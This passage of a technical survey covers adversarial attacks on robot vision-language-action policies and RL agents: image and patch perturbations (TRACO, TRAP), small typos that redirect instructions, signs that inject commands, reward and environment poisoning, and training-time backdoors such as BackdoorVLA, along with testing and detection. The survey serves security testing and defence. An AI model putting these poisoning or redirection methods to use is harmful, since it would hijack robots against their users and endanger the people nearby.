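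Because the same δ affects every step, an adjustment that improves the placing of the cup can spoil the grasp. TRACO compares each attacked run with a successful run of the adversary's task to find where the attacked run falls behind. It then adjusts δ mainly for that point, while still including the earlier steps that already work.

### Results on LIBERO and SimplerEnv

Ye and colleagues tested TRACO on five VLAs in LIBERO. PI, GR00T and LangForce produce a block of movements by gradually refining random numbers, FAST outputs coded movements one after another, and OFT outputs the movement values directly. In the whole-image tests, the adversary could change every pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. In the patch tests, the adversary could replace about 3.5% of the image with anything. Each model was tested on five pairs of tasks, with ten layouts used to build the attack ("seen")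 and ten that were not ("unseen").

The first number in each cell is the ASR of an attack that matches recorded movements, and the second is TRACO's.

| Model | Whole image, seen | Whole image, unseen | Patch, seen | Patch, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI | 54.8% → 89.2% | 45.6% → 79.6% | 56.0% → 69.6% | 54.0% → 67.2% |
| GR00T | 63.2% → 96.4% | 60.0% → 93.6% | 36.0% → 50.8% | 39.6% → 48.0% |
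| LangForce | 76.4% → 89.6% | 77.6% → 81.6% | 68.8% → 69.2% | 68.8% → 68.4% |
| FAST | 11.6% → 56.8% | 8.8% → 45.2% | 48.4% → 58.8% | 45.2% → 51.6% |
| OFT | 28.4% → 94.0% | 24.0% → 79.6% | 23.6% → 19.2% | 23.2% → 18.0% |
| Average | 46.9% → 85.2% | 43.2% → 75.9% | 46.6% → 53.5% | 46.2% → 50.6% |

Random noise under the same limits had an average ASR of about 0%, so the robots don't wander into the adversary's task by accident.

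With whole-image perturbations, rebuilding the targets made the attack more effective against every model, and OFT went from fairly resistant to almost fully controllable. Testing with only the older attack would have ranked OFT among the safest of the five models, even though it was one of the easiest to redirect.

TRACO helped patch attacks much less than whole-image attacks, and with patches OFT's ASR fell. On seen layouts it fell from 59 successes in 250 trials to 48, which could be chance, but it fell by a similar amount on unseen layouts. The whole-image and patch columns can't be compared directly because the tasks differ. Most patch tests only changed which grocery item the robot put in a basket, while the whole-image tests included switches such as turning on a stove instead of putting cream cheese in a bowl.

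Ye and colleagues measured how much each of TRACO's two ingredients contributed to attacks on PI. With whole-image perturbations, the ASR on seen layouts was 43.6% with fixed targets, 58.4% with rebuilt targets, and 89.2% when the attack also concentrated on the point where progress stalled. Concentrating the attack therefore added about twice as much as rebuilding the targets, although the argument about recorded paths explains only the gain from rebuilding. With patches, the corresponding rates were 50.4%, 64.8% and 69.6%, so rebuilding the targets added more.

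TRACO was also faster than matching recorded movements. Building a whole-image attack on PI took about an hour and a half on one graphics processor, including an average of 50 simulated robot runs, compared with more than six and a half hours for matching recorded movements.

The SimplerEnv tests used patches on InstructVLA, and all five task pairs changed which object the robot picked up.

| What the patch targets | Seen, recorded targets → TRACO | Unseen, recorded targets → TRACO |
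|---|---|---|
| Movements only | 8.8% → 12.8% | 9.6% → 7.2% |
| Plan only | 11.2% → 30.4% | 10.4% → 20.0% |
| Plan and movements (TRAP) | 64.0% → 72.8% | 44.0% → 53.6% |

Movement matching does badly here but averaged 46.9% in LIBERO. One likely reason is that the LIBERO models don't write a plan that could keep steering the robot toward the user's task. TRAP's 64.0% is nearly twice the 33.7% that Huang, Zhu and colleagues measured on the same model with different task pairs. Success rates from the two papers are therefore not comparable, even when the attack and the attacked model have the same names.

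### What weakens these attacks

The adversary in TRACO has white-box access and can run the VLA repeatedly with any instruction. An attacker with access only to a related model would do much worse. Ye and colleagues computed patches on InstructVLA and tried them on a variant that also senses the arm's joints and writes no plan, where the highest ASR was 12.0% on seen layouts and 8.0% on unseen ones. Huang, Zhu and colleagues found that a patch's ASR fell from about 48% to 18% when they moved it to a differently trained version of MolmoAct.

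Rewording the instruction can weaken the attack nearly as much. When the instruction changed from "pick orange" to sentences such as "Grasp and lift the orange", TRAP's ASR on InstructVLA fell from 64.0% to 24.4%. TRACO's ASR fell further, from 72.8% to 19.6%. TRACO adapts its targets to the robot's new states, but keeps the user's instruction fixed during optimisation.

This weakness may be due more to InstructVLA than to the attack. Huang, Zhu and colleagues found that paraphrasing caused a similar drop in ASR on InstructVLA, from 67.4% to 25.1%, but only reduced it from 72.0% to 70.6% on MolmoAct. They suggest that InstructVLA is sensitive to wording because it plans in words, whereas MolmoAct plans with a path. The ASR of TRACO's whole-image attacks on the five LIBERO models also fell only slightly, from 85.2% to 81.2% on seen layouts. A robot's owner can't count on users' varied phrasing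 for protection, and a tester should measure its effect on the particular model.

Making one patch work against many instructions is harder. Huang, Zhu and colleagues tried this with four instructions per model. When the instructions concerned objects in the scene, the attack success rate was 0.7% on MolmoAct, 6.0% on GraspVLA and 25.0% on InstructVLA. When the instructions concerned objects that mostly weren't there, the rate rose to 35.7%, 21.0% and 65.0%. Instructions that the robot can carry out are evidently harder to override than ones that make no sense in the scene, so testing with irrelevant instructions would exaggerate the danger.

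A patch also has to stay visible. In simulation, when the central tenth of the patch was covered, the ASR was 2.8% on MolmoAct, 20.0% on InstructVLA and zero on GraspVLA. Even so, both teams redirected real robot arms with printed patches in some trials.

### Does competence help the attacker?

An attacker with a VLA's weights can get the target behaviour from the model itself by giving it their own instruction, even in states where something has already gone wrong, whereas RAT and BIA need a source outside the victim. This difference is the main argument that broad competence makes a robot easier to redirect.

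GR00T's results fit the argument. Its whole-image ASR averaged 96.4% over five task pairs, so every pair must have reached at least 82%. Those pairs include tasks with very different movements. On the window-closing arm, by contrast, BIA opened the window in at most 12% of trials.

A VLA's ability to recover from mistakes could also help the adversary, because the model steers back towards whichever task it is currently doing. Ye and colleagues point out that their method depends on this. If the model can't get back to the adversary's task from the states it reaches under attack, its outputs in those states are poor targets.

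A robot's competence also roughly limits the ASR, because a robot that usually fails at a task will usually fail at it under attack too. Without an attack, GraspVLA completed 94.2% of its tasks and MolmoAct 50.4%. TRAP redirected GraspVLA in 75.8% of trials and MolmoAct in 48.1%. Before attacking, a tester should therefore measure how often the robot completes the target task when asked to do it. An ASR of 45% means near-total control if the robot completes the task 50% of the time when asked, but much less control if it does so 95% of the time.

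But none of these comparisons varies competence alone. GraspVLA and MolmoAct differ in design, training data and simulator, and GraspVLA only picks things up. The gap between the window arm and GR00T is even harder to interpret, because BIA altered 39 coordinates without access to the arm's parameters, while TRACO altered a whole image and could calculate the effect of every pixel. A single-task policy with a camera might be just as easy to redirect if the attacker had the same access as TRACO.

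Lack of skill at a task doesn't guarantee that a robot is safe from being made to do it. SA-RL, for example, made a window-opening arm close windows. An adversary can also train a separate policy for the task and use that policy's movements as targets, as RAT does. The victim's own skill at the task saves such an adversary work but isn't essential.

The weakness might also come from the way VLAs use instructions. If a model infers much of its task from the image, a false image could override the instruction no matter how many skills the model has. LangForce is weak evidence against this explanation. Its developers trained it to make its actions depend on the instruction, yet it was among the easiest of the five models to redirect with a patch. The evidence is weak because LangForce also differs from the other models in other ways.

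A direct test would use two copies of the same VLA, trained on equal amounts of data from the same kitchen. Copy A learns to put cups in the sink, and copy B learns to put them in the sink or the bin. The tester then tries to make each copy put the cup in the bin, using the same attack budget and copy B's movements as the targets for both. If the two are equally easy to redirect, the extra skill matters only as a source of targets, which an adversary could get elsewhere. If copy A is harder to redirect, having the skill is itself a vulnerability, and developers would have a security reason to leave out skills that a robot doesn't need.

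## Redirecting an instruction-following robot through words

A VLA receives its instruction again with every new camera image, so a change in wording can affect every decision in a run. Even harmless differences in wording can change what a robot does in ways its user couldn't predict. An adversary can search for wording that produces the behaviour they want.

### How much one word can matter

In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) compared instructions that differ by a single edit. They tested two VLAs from the company Physical Intelligence, π₀ and π₀.₅, in simulation. π₀.₅ turned on a stove in all 50 trials when the instruction was "switch on the stove", but in only one of 50 when it was "switch on the hot plate". In another task, replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered the same model's success rate by 56 percentage points. In one case, writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised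 the success rate by 44 points.

These are the most striking results of a large search. For π₀.₅, Watts and Cui tested 426 pairs of wordings without correcting for the number of tests, and they expect about 21 of the differences to be due to chance. A drop from 100% to 2% is clearly real, but some of the smaller differences may not be. Among tasks that π₀.₅ was fine-tuned on, 44% of the pairs differed significantly, compared with only 5% among other tasks, which is about what chance would produce.

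Convoluted rewordings followed the same pattern, cutting success from 97% to 47% on the practised tasks but leaving it at about 50% on the others. Watts and Cui suggest that the model uses language only where it learned to in training.

A robot that does the same thing however its instruction is worded may be ignoring the instruction. Watts and Cui cite LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of LIBERO, on which neither paraphrases nor nonsense changed success rates, because the policy repeated a memorised movement. By contrast, *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that random sentences lowered the success of all four policies tested. How much the words matter also depends on the task. In LIBERO's goal suite, all the tasks share one scene, so the robot can identify its task only from the instruction.

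Good language understanding may not be enough to prevent these failures. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) traces failures on paraphrased instructions to the part of the network that produces movements, while the part that processes language still contained the correct task. Testers also cannot infer robustness to wording from robustness to changed images. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), success on paraphrased instructions ranged from 51% to 82% across models, and one model ranked second for overall robustness but fifth for paraphrases.

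### An instruction that still reads like the user's

Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, study an adversary who chooses one instruction before the run starts and changes nothing else. The changed instruction must still read as the user's command, because the user or a filter might notice if the adversary openly asked for their own task. In the main example, the user wants a bowl on the stove and the adversary wants it on a plate.

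The changed instruction has to pass four automatic checks:

- It differs from the user's instruction by at most 12 inserted, deleted or replaced characters.
- It is readable as an instruction.
- It contains no word or synonym for the adversary's target, and no phrase that corrects or overrides the command.
- It still names the user's object, destination and spatial relation once software has corrected the spelling, and a language model agrees that the task is the same.

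Most of the successful changes are small typing errors. The attack succeeds only if the bowl is on the plate and not on the stove at the end of the run. Dropping the bowl or briefly touching the plate with it doesn't count.

The adversary can find such an instruction without the VLA's parameters, but must be able to run the VLA in the task's environment. As in TRACO, the image attack of Ye and colleagues, the VLA supplies the target movements. At each state the robot reaches under a candidate instruction, the search compares the robot's movement with those the VLA would make under the user's instruction and under the adversary's. It favours candidates that bring the movement closer to the adversary's task, runs the best ones, and adds the states they reach to the comparison.

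Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested nine VLAs on four LIBERO suites. They attacked only pairs of tasks where the robot completed both the user's task and the adversary's task when openly asked.

| Model | User's task, no attack | Adversary's task, when asked | ASR | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 69.4% | 91.8% | 3.7 |
| MolmoAct | 86.6% | 82.1% | 93.4% | 3.1 |
| π₀.₅ | 94.2% | 91.7% | 97.5% | 2.6 |
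| Octo | 75.1% | 70.8% | 88.6% | 4.2 |
| SmolVLA | 88.8% | 85.4% | 94.7% | 3.3 |
| GR00T-N1 | 93.9% | 92.6% | 96.8% | 2.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 94.8% | 93.9% | 3.8 |
| π₀-FAST | 85.5% | 82.9% | 95.6% | 2.4 |
| VLA-0 | 94.7% | 91.9% | 82.8% | 5.4 |

These rates are higher than those of the image attacks, but the two sets of rates aren't comparable. For instance, TRAP's rate on MolmoAct includes trials in which the robot might have failed the adversary's task even if it had been asked to do it.

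The simulated tests also measured success from the starting position the adversary had used in the search. For the four of the nine models whose movements are partly random, they also fixed the randomness in advance. The search could run up to 128 candidates for each pair of tasks. If each had an independent 3% chance of putting the bowl on the plate by luck, at least one would succeed about 98% of the time. A control with random edits suggests luck explains only a small part of the result. On π₀.₅ in the goal suite, random edits that passed the same checks succeeded for 11.7% of the pairs, compared with 95.1% for the full search. But a high ASR from one starting position doesn't show that the same typing error would work after someone has moved the bowl.

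The models did the adversary's task surprisingly often when asked. π₀.₅ did so in 91.7% of cases, whereas Watts and Cui measured 52% for π₀.₅ on LIBERO tasks outside its fine-tuning. This may be because the models had been trained on most of the adversary's tasks. If so, the attack selected a familiar task, which is easier than getting a robot to do something new.

The number of queries the attack needs is also uncertain. Puthumanaillam and colleagues report an average of 41.6 queries to the model per success on π₀.₅. But under their counting rules, scoring 50 candidates on a single image would take 150 queries, so a tester will probably need far more than the reported average.

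Comparing movements at the states reached under attack improved this search, as it did TRACO. Without those states, the attack success rate in the goal suite fell from 95.1% to 79.3%. Unlike TRACO, this search keeps comparisons from earlier rounds. This may work because the search uses them to rank whole instructions, whereas TRACO has to fit one small perturbation to all its comparisons.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues also looked for the part of the instruction that caused the redirection. When they restored π₀.₅'s internal signals for the misspelt destination to their normal values, the model's first movements no longer resembled those of the adversary's task. Restoring the signals for words such as "put" or "bowl" had little effect.

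### When the robot must reach the adversary's target

Puthumanaillam and colleagues prove a bound on how far the attacked robot can end up from a reference run that starts in the same state and reaches the adversary's target. In practice, the controller for the reference run is the same VLA, given the adversary's instruction.

At decision k, let eₖ be the difference between the attacked robot's movement and the one the reference controller would make in that same state. After K decisions, the distance δ between the two final states satisfies

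δ ≤ L_u × Σₖ α^(K−1−k) eₖ, where α = L_s + L_u L_ref and k runs from 0 to K − 1

The three constants limit how sensitive the system is. L_s limits how much an existing difference in state can grow in one step, L_u limits how much a difference in movement can change the next state, and L_ref limits how much the reference controller's movement can change with the state.

Suppose all three runs below consist of three decisions, with L_s = L_u = 1 and L_ref = 0.2, so α = 1.2. (The numbers are invented.)

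| Mismatch at each decision | Bound on the final distance |
|---|---|
| 1 cm, 1 cm, 1 cm | 1.44 + 1.2 + 1 = 3.64 cm |
| 2 cm, 1 cm, 1 cm | 2.88 + 1.2 + 1 = 5.08 cm |
| 1 cm, 1 cm, 2 cm | 1.44 + 1.2 + 2 = 4.64 cm |

The theorem guarantees that the attack succeeds if the bound is no larger than either of two margins. One is how far the bowl can be from its final position in the reference run and still count as on the plate. The other is how far it can be from that position without counting as on the stove. (A further constant converts distances between states into distances between the positions that decide success; here it is 1.) If the smaller margin is 5 cm, success is guaranteed in the first and third runs, and possible but not guaranteed in the second. The extra centimetre matters more at the start because it has longer to grow.

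With 30 decisions and a mismatch of 1 cm at each, the bound is almost 12 metres, which is useless for a robot on a table. The bound is this large partly because the formula treats every reaction of the reference controller as one that could enlarge an error, but a controller that detects the bowl is further left and moves left reduces the error. The theorem also assumes that small changes in movement have small effects, which fails when a gripper just misses the rim of a bowl. Puthumanaillam and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions may hold only in parts of a run, and that attacks can succeed without them.

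The formula still helps decide what to measure, because every eₖ refers to a state that the attacked robot reaches, and recorded images may not include those states. On π₀.₅, the changed instruction kept the robot's movements closer to the adversary's task than to the user's for most of the run.

### Rewording that helps the user

Someone who wants the robot to succeed can search for better words in much the same way. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) kept the VLA's parameters fixed and trained a second model to reword the instruction while the robot works. Each time, before the VLA chooses new movements, this model receives the current camera image and the user's request, and writes the instruction the VLA will follow.

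To train the rewording model, Jeong and colleagues had another model describe videos of the robot's behaviour step by step. A language model then wrote 16 variations of each sequence of descriptions. They ran the robot with these variations, kept the sequence that most improved its success, and trained the rewording model on the results.

In one test on a real arm, a person removed a green cube from the correct basket after the robot had put it there. With the original instruction, the VLA then put the cube in the wrong basket. When the rewording model issued a new instruction naming the correct basket, the robot recovered. In simulation, continual rewording succeeded in 75.0% of trials, compared with 71.3% when the instruction was reworded only once, before the run.

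In the settings used for training, the full method improved the VLA's success by 24.7% in simulation and 65.0% on the real arm. Rewording can also make the robot perform worse, so a further component predicts whether it will help and otherwise leaves the user's instruction alone. Jeong and colleagues set the threshold for rewording so that only about 10% of the test cases in which rewording had done harm would exceed it. Among the simulated cases where rewording was harmful, this reduced the share that the system reworded from 38.9% to 9.3%.

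The guarantee behind this threshold holds only if new cases resemble the ones used to set it, and an adversary can choose cases that don't.

Jeong and colleagues describe rewording as a Markov decision process in which the actions are sentences and the VLA is part of the environment, much as Yamabe and colleagues did with false observations. Jeong and colleagues reward completion of the user's task, but rewarding completion of a different task would train an adversary. Their rewording model can state the task openly, while the adversary in Puthumanaillam and colleagues' test has to disguise the request.

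The sizes of the two effects aren't directly comparable. The adversary gets many attempts at one starting position and needs only one to work. The helpful model has to choose words for new scenes, including some where no wording helps because the VLA lacks the skill.

Automatic rewording gives attackers another target. Watts and Cui's system rewrites each instruction once, using rules distilled from earlier trials, and improved π₀'s success by a relative 16% to 27% on new tasks with several kinds of wording. Users of such a system may never see the rewritten instruction, so anyone who can alter the rewriting software could replace "sink" with "bin" while the user's screen still showed "sink". A test of the whole system therefore has to log both the original and the rewritten instruction.

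### Robots that follow a written plan

Some robots use a language model to break a request into steps, which other software carries out. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) attacked three such planners in *Exploring the Robustness of Decision-Level Through Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Embodied Models*. They had white-box access to the planners and added optimised text to the request. In 500 cases in their dataset, EIRAD, the adversary's goal is only to make the plan irrelevant, and in another 500 it is to make the plan include a particular task.

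When the adversary's task was harmless, the attack succeeded against the three planners in 72%, 95% and 97% of cases. Liu, Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if one step in the plan was sufficiently similar to the target task, even if no robot carried it out. People who read the successful plans judged that 81%, 95% and 88% of them could be executed in the scene, so the attack produced a workable plan about 58% of the time against the planner with the lowest success rate. When the adversary wanted only an irrelevant plan, fewer than half of the successful attacks produced one that could be executed.

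The models in these tests are now old, so their success rates are weak evidence about current planners. The InstructVLA results in *TRAP* show that the difference between changing a plan and changing what the robot does still matters. Attacks have also bypassed the safety training of language models that control robots.

Later attacks often don't need access to the request, because a planner that receives camera images can also read text in the scene.

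### Signs that a robot reads as commands

A vision-language model that chooses a vehicle's next action may treat a written sign as an instruction. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studies an adversary who can put up a sign but can't touch the vehicle or its software. The adversary knows the developer's standing instructions to the model and can practise on it beforehand, but doesn't need its parameters.

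Writing a command on a sign is often not enough to redirect a system. In two examples, a driving system correctly stopped for pedestrians although a person was holding a sign with a command to go. When Burbano and colleagues changed the colours of one of these signs but kept the words, the system proceeded. Their attack therefore searches over both wording and appearance for one sign that works across many images of the scene.

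In simulation, the attack's highest success rates were 95.5% against a system that tracks objects from the air, 81.8% against a driving system and 72.8% against a drone choosing where to land. On a real robotic vehicle, the highest rate was at least 87%. These attacks succeed when the model gives the answer the adversary wants. The physical result also depends on what the vehicle's other software does with that answer.

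*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar attack that is prepared without trial runs on the deployed system. It succeeded more than 80% of the time against a ground vehicle with a camera, under varied distance, lighting and text rotation. Robots that handle objects are also vulnerable. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (2026) covers 20 written texts aimed at a sorting robot, including signs that redefine its task and signs written as if by someone in authority.

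An adversary can use a sign to give a robot commands only if the robot can read. But reading may also help the robot recognise that a sign conflicts with what is happening around it, as the driving system did when it stopped for the pedestrians. The test plan has to specify which signs the robot should follow, because obeying a sign isn't always a failure. A delivery robot, for example, should obey "Road closed" but ignore a stranger's note telling it to leave the parcel elsewhere.

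### Varying the words in a test

Suppose again that the user wants a cup in the sink and the adversary wants it in the bin. The tester runs the robot with each of these instructions and records how often the cup ends up in either place:

| Instruction | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| The user's instruction, as in training | Clean performance |
| The adversary's task, openly stated | Whether the robot can do that task |
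| An unrelated sentence | Whether the robot uses its instruction at all |
| Paraphrases written by ordinary users | How often wording causes failure or redirection by accident |
| Random edits, with as many attempts as the attack | How often luck produces the adversary's result |
| The attack's instruction, from new starting positions | How much control the adversary has |

Testing the effect of added context requires separate trials, in which the tester can surround the same request with polite remarks, reasons or irrelevant details and check whether the robot still does the user's task. In the sorting-robot tests, the commands also varied in how clearly they stated the destination and the sorting rule. If a request is vague, such as "tidy these up", the robot may be more likely to take the missing details from a sign.

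Which changes an attacker could realistically make depends on whether the words are typed, spoken or written on a sign. Someone with access to the software can alter a typed instruction by one character, but a misspelling is lost when the instruction is spoken aloud, unless the speech recogniser reproduces it. A sign may be in view for only part of a run. For each source, the tester should record who could change the words, when they could do so, and whether the user's original instruction still applies.

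Testing whether users would notice a changed instruction requires human participants. Puthumanaillam and colleagues used human labels to tune the language model that judged whether an instruction had kept its meaning, but no person checked the instructions during the search. People may also agree that a misspelt sentence still means "put the bowl on the stove" and still notice the misspelling. A tester can show changed instructions, mixed with unchanged ones, to people who know the robot's job but not the attack, and ask them to report anything odd and predict what the robot will do. If most of them spot the error in an instruction to put a cup in the sink but still expect the robot to put it there, they have noticed the change without recognising the danger.

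## Checking for behaviour planted during training

The tests described so far change a trained agent's images, sensor readings or instructions. They can miss behaviour that an adversary planted during training.

An attacker can plant a target policy by tampering with the agent's rewards or training environment. The agent then shows the target behaviour in every run, so comparing its behaviour with and without an attack reveals little difference. For example, a robot trained to put a cup in the bin does so in both cases.

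An adversary can also plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The agent behaves normally without the trigger, and a test is unlikely to include it by chance. If the trigger is a blue cube on the table, changing each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels won't make a blue cube appear. A search for the most damaging patch may also find some other pattern that disrupts the robot's behaviour and miss the planted trigger.

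### Teaching a policy by altering rewards

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, look for the smallest change to an environment that makes a target policy the best one to learn. They judge a policy π by ρ(π), its average reward per step over an endless run. If the adversary changes only the rewards, from R to R̂, the problem is

minimise over R̂: ‖R̂ − R‖

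subject to: ρ(π_tgt) ≥ ρ(π) + m for every other policy π, with ρ computed from R̂

The size of the change, ‖R̂ − R‖, can be the largest change to any single reward or the sum of all the changes. The margin m ensures that the target policy is clearly the best.

With 10 states and four actions there are over a million policies to compare with the target. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that it is enough to check those that differ from it in a single state, of which there are 30. If the adversary only lowers the rewards of unwanted actions, the solution is a formula:

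R̂(s, a) = R(s, a) − max(0, (ρ(π′) − ρ(π_tgt) + m) / μ′(s))

Here π′ is the policy that follows the target policy in every state except s, where it takes the unwanted action a. The share of time π′ spends in s is μ′(s), and both values of ρ are calculated from the original rewards.

In an invented example, a robot is either at the sink or at the bin. At each step it tries to stay or to leave, and succeeds 90% of the time. It gets a reward of 1 for each step it begins at the sink and 0 for each step it begins at the bin. Its best policy is to stay at the sink and leave the bin, which gives an average reward of 0.9 per step. The adversary wants it to leave the sink and stay at the bin, which gives an average of 0.1, and chooses a margin of 0.1.

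A robot that chose to stay in both places would spend half its time at the sink and earn 0.5. The penalty for staying at the sink is therefore (0.5 − 0.1 + 0.1) / 0.5 = 1. The penalty for leaving the bin is also 1. The table compares this solution with two others that also make the adversary's policy better than any other by at least 0.1.

| Place and action | Original reward | Penalties only | Smallest largest change | Kept between 0 and 1 |
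|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink, stay | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sink, leave | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Bin, stay | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Bin, leave | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

With penalties only, the adversary's policy still earns 0.1 per step, while the robot's original best policy now earns −0.1. Once the robot has learned to wait at the bin, it receives only true rewards, so the adversary hardly has to interfere. The solution in the next column halves the largest change, but the adversary has to keep altering rewards throughout training.

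A tester can detect this kind of teaching by scoring the finished policy with a trusted copy of the reward. In the example, the robot would earn 0.1 per step instead of 0.9. The rewards logged during training can't be used for this check because the adversary has altered them. With the rewards in the last column, the log would show a reasonable 0.6 per step, and every value would be in the normal range.

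Xu and Singh (2023) point out in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a harmful policy can score well on the true reward too, so the tester also has to check for particular behaviours, such as where the cups end up.

### When such teaching is possible

If there is no limit on the rewards, an adversary can always make the target policy the best one. Rakhsha and colleagues assume that the adversary knows the original rewards and transition probabilities, but not the agent's learning algorithm. Xu and Singh's adversary needs only the target policy and a view of the agent's states and actions. It subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the distance between the agent's action and the target action. They tested this on several simulated tasks, including HalfCheetah, and report that the agents' actions came close to the target actions.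 The method depends on a large enough penalty and an agent that is good at finding the best policy.

Changing where actions lead, instead of what they earn, doesn't always work. If every state and action earns the same reward, for example, no change to the transitions can make one policy better than another. Rakhsha and colleagues give a sufficient condition for success, which is roughly that taking the target action and then following the target policy is better than taking the unwanted action and landing in the worst state, by enough to cover the margin.

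This can fail in the sink and bin example. Suppose the adversary can change only where the unwanted actions lead, and makes the robot go to the bin whenever it tries to stay at the sink. A robot that tries to stay in both places then earns about 0.09 per step. The adversary's policy earns 0.10, so the adversary cannot achieve a margin of 0.1.

An adversary may also influence training just by controlling another agent that the victim learns alongside. In an example from *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023), the victim earns 1 for matching its partner's choice of A or B, 0 for a mismatch, and r for doing nothing. The adversary wants the victim to do nothing. Its best strategy is to make the partner choose A and B equally often, which lowers the expected reward for guessing to 0.5. The attack therefore works only if r is at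 least 0.5 plus the required margin. An adversary who controlled the rewards could raise r above 1.

Mohammadi and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether an attack through a partner is possible, so probably no method can answer the question quickly in every case. This doesn't guarantee protection, because particular cases can be easy, as this one is.

### A backdoor that starts a long movement

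*PolicyGuard* describes a backdoored policy as two policies in one:

π(·|s) = π_fail(s) if the trigger is present, and π_win(s) otherwise

In *PolicyGuard* (2026), the hidden policy makes the agent lose, but an adversary can plant any target policy instead. The trigger may be a mark in the observation or a particular action by another agent. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) points out that any opponent who knows the trigger can use the backdoor.

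*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on three VLAs: OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π₀-fast. Most earlier attacks had been tried only on OpenVLA in simulation. The benchmark covers six attacks on finished models and three backdoors, using four LIBERO suites and a real Franka arm. The attacks on finished models carried over poorly between models. A patch attack that made OpenVLA fail every trial made π₀-fast fail only 25% of trials. BadVLA, a backdoor that makes the robot fail, caused average failure rates above 98% on all three models. This consistency is less surprising given that the adversary trains the backdoor into each model separately.

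Existing attacks made robots fail or stop, so Li and colleagues built BackdoorVLA to make them perform a whole sequence of movements chosen by the adversary. In 4% of the training demonstrations, they added an everyday object, such as a popcorn container, to the images and a code word to the instruction, and replaced the demonstrated movements with the adversary's sequence. Ordinary training on the altered and unaltered demonstrations then teaches the model to do its normal tasks and to perform the adversary's sequence when the object and code word appear.

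| Model | Adversary's sequence, with trigger | User's task, without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 75.35% | 87.63% |
| SpatialVLA | 51.63% | 61.00% |
| π₀-fast | 48.23% | 75.50% |

On OpenVLA, the backdoor worked in every trial of the object suite but in only 19.2% of trials in LIBERO-10, whose tasks are longer and more varied. Li and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the two triggers. The code word alone worked better on average (66.7%) than the trigger object alone (46.2%) or the two together (58.4%).

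The right-hand column would not alarm a buyer, because the backdoored OpenVLA completed its normal tasks more often than the ordinary OpenVLA did in Wang, Han and colleagues' tests without a patch (76.5%). Li and colleagues don't report how often the robot performed the adversary's sequence with no trigger present. A tester needs that figure to tell whether the trigger causes the sequence or the robot performs it anyway.

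The Franka arm experiment used two backdoored copies of π₀-fast. The user's task was to put a blue cup on a plate. When a blue cube was in view and the instruction contained the code word, one copy was meant to put a piece of fried chicken in the rubbish can, and the other was meant to put the chicken on the plate. In an evaluation of 200 trials, the adversary's sequence succeeded 50% of the time on average, and the normal task succeeded 60% of the time. Since the arm often failed at its normal task, 50% is a high degree of control.

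Simple defences worked poorly. Adding noise to the images or the instruction left the attack's success rate on OpenVLA at about 76%. Using a language model to screen instructions for triggers lowered it to 55%. Putting a protective sentence before every instruction lowered it to zero, but the robot then failed all its normal tasks.

### Backdoors that keep rewards in range

To plant a backdoor in a reinforcement-learning agent, an adversary has to make the target action look rewarding whenever the trigger is present. Earlier attacks did this by inserting very large rewards and penalties. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) observes that every environment has natural limits on its rewards. In the Atari game Q*bert, rewards lie between 0 and 1, but two earlier attacks inserted values as high as 6 and as low as −5. A simple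 range check catches these values, and many training programs already clip rewards, which makes the attacks much weaker.

Rathbun and colleagues give a small example in which an adversary limited to rewards between 0 and 1 fails. One action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, while the target action ends the episode with no reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first action is worth 99. The adversary can raise the target action's value only to 1, so the agent will never prefer it.

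Their attack alters the agent's memory instead. After an episode, the adversary picks steps where the agent's action worked well, inserts the trigger into the recorded observation, and replaces the recorded action with the target action. In the altered records, the target action leads to the 99, plus a bonus of 1 that is within the limits. Rathbun and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the attack, the target action is always best when the trigger is present, and the best policy without the trigger is unchanged. An agent that learns perfectly would therefore show no loss of clean performance.

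The attack induced the target action 100% of the time in five of seven simulated environments, after altering between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training steps. It reached 93% in a network-defence task after altering 1% of steps, and 62% in a motorway-merging task after altering 10%. The two earlier attacks stayed below 6% in both tasks when they had to respect the limits. In all seven environments, the target was one fixed action, such as "accelerate", which is much simpler than BackdoorVLA's sequences.

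A range check is still worth running, but passing it rules out only crude tampering. Because this attack changes actions after the agent has taken them, a developer could also compare the training records with a separate log of the commands the agent sent. The adversary would then have to alter both to avoid detection.

### What detectors find

A tester can't try every possible trigger. 1,000 everyday objects and 10,000 words make 10 million object-word pairs, and testing each pair for one minute would take one robot 19 years. A trigger can also be a colour, a position or another machine's movements.

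*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) makes the search more efficient by looking for sequences of an opponent's actions that make the agent do badly. But this can miss a backdoor that makes a robot do a different task competently. It may also flag weaknesses that nobody planted, such as the one that made the runner in Gleave and colleagues' experiments fall over when its opponent lay down.

Other methods monitor the agent as it works. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) detects shifts in how often a policy chooses each action, but leaves continuous actions, which most robot arms use, to future work. To detect visual triggers, *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small image region that disturbs a VLA's internal signals and checks whether hiding that region returns them to normal.

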